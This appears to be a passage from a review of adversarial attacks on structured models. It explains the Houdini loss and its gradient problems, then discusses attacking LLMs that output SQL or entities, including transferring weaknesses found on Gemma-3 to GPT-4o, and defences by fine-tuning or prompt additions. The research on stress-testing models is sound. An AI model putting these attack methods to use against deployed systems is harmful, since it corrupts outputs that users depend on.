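Another problem with the comparison to expert rules is that some of the full method's advantage may come from extra attempts, not from learning better strategies. For Gemma-3, the expert rules exposed failures on 54.07% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, the same as the full method after one round. The full method reached 84.45% after three rounds. More attempts also give a model more chances to fail at random. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, it has a 26% chance of failing at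 least once in six tries, even with no edits. Asking the original question equally often would separate random failures from those caused by the edits.

### Houdini and a fixed correct output

Researchers attacked structured models in speech and vision before Han and colleagues attacked parsers. In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) wanted an attack to target the measure used to evaluate each task, such as the percentage of wrong words in a transcript. Such measures change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. Attackers had instead used the training loss, which may not track the measure closely.

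Houdini multiplies the task's own error measure by a smooth probability:

H = P(g(x, y) − g(x, ŷ) < γ) × ℓ(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct output, ŷ is the model's prediction, g is the score the model gives each output, and ℓ is the task error. The random variable γ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the wrong prediction scores one point higher than the correct output, the probability is 0.84. With a task error of 0.5, H is then 0.42, and it approaches 0.5 as the difference in scores grows. Because g changes smoothly with the input, the attacker can follow its gradient.

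When the model is right, ŷ = y and ℓ is zero, so the attacker has to choose another output as ŷ, such as the one with the second-highest score. The gradient also contains the factor e^(−δ²/2), where δ is the difference between the two scores. Cisse and colleagues expect δ to be small, but in the parsing example of *Casey hugged Kim*, the correct tree leads by 5, so the factor is about 0.000004 and the gradient almost vanishes. Using Houdini on that parser would require rescaling the scores. Han and colleagues avoid the problem by using REINFORCE, which doesn't need a gradient through the reward but needs many more samples.

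Cisse and colleagues tested Houdini on a model that locates a person's joints, using 3,000 images. They measured the percentage of joints the model placed within half a head's length of the correct position. Houdini reduced this percentage to zero in about 100 steps, while an attack on the training loss hadn't done so after 300. Houdini also needed less visible noise to reduce it to 50% (0.0037 against 0.0048 on their scale). When the attacker wanted one specific wrong pose, the two methods needed almost the same noise to reach 50%.

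The correct output is safer to treat as fixed here, because faint noise in an image doesn't change where a person's elbow is. In speech, Cisse and colleagues used a listening test to check that people couldn't tell the altered recordings from the originals, so the correct transcript should stay the same. One altered recording, built using a different model, also led Google Voice to produce a wrong transcript. They also made an image segmentation system, which assigns each pixel to an object, outline a cartoon character that wasn't in the picture. Treating the correct output as fixed is much riskier for a parser, as the earlier example of replacing *am* with *fire* showed.

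### Large language models as victims

The attacker needs only the victim's output, so in principle it could attack a large language model that returns entities or SQL. Choosing references B and C is harder. Language models trained on similar text may share errors, so using two more of them as references could hide those errors. A fine-tuned extractor or a parser with a built-in grammar might be a better second reference, even if it is less accurate.

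Some evidence suggests that different models share weaknesses in text-to-SQL. Wang and colleagues attacked GPT-4o for one round with a list of weaknesses they had compiled by attacking Gemma-3, and GPT-4o failed on 65.8% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the expert rules did against GPT-4o, so we can't tell how much the list from Gemma-3 contributed.

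*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter way to use references. The edited question must make the target model fail while the other models still give the known correct answer, which is a single letter because the questions are multiple-choice. When the correct structure of an edited sentence is unknown, the references can only be required to agree with each other.

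Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. An attacker could run each model several times and compare the most frequent results, but this multiplies the computation needed for training. The attacker would also need a rule for scoring output that a program can't read. If a missing bracket counts as a complete failure, the attacker may learn to break the format without affecting the model's analysis of the sentence.

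A model can be retrained when its parameters are available. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,580 adversarial examples. Its accuracy rose from 4.4% to 9.6% on adversarial questions and from 42.6% to 52.9% on ordinary ones. The examples came from the training portion of the same benchmark, and they did not compare the model with one fine-tuned on unaltered questions. Training on the benchmark's questions, altered or not, could explain much of the gain, which was larger in percentage points on ordinary questions.

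Users of a closed model may be able to change only the prompt. Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 how a text had been edited, but found no consistent improvement. More specific information may be more useful. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that text-to-SQL models were sensitive to how the same data was arranged in tables. Adding a description of the database's entities and their relationships improved performance significantly. The question set was small, and the edits changed the database's layout, so it isn't clear that the same information would help against a reworded question.
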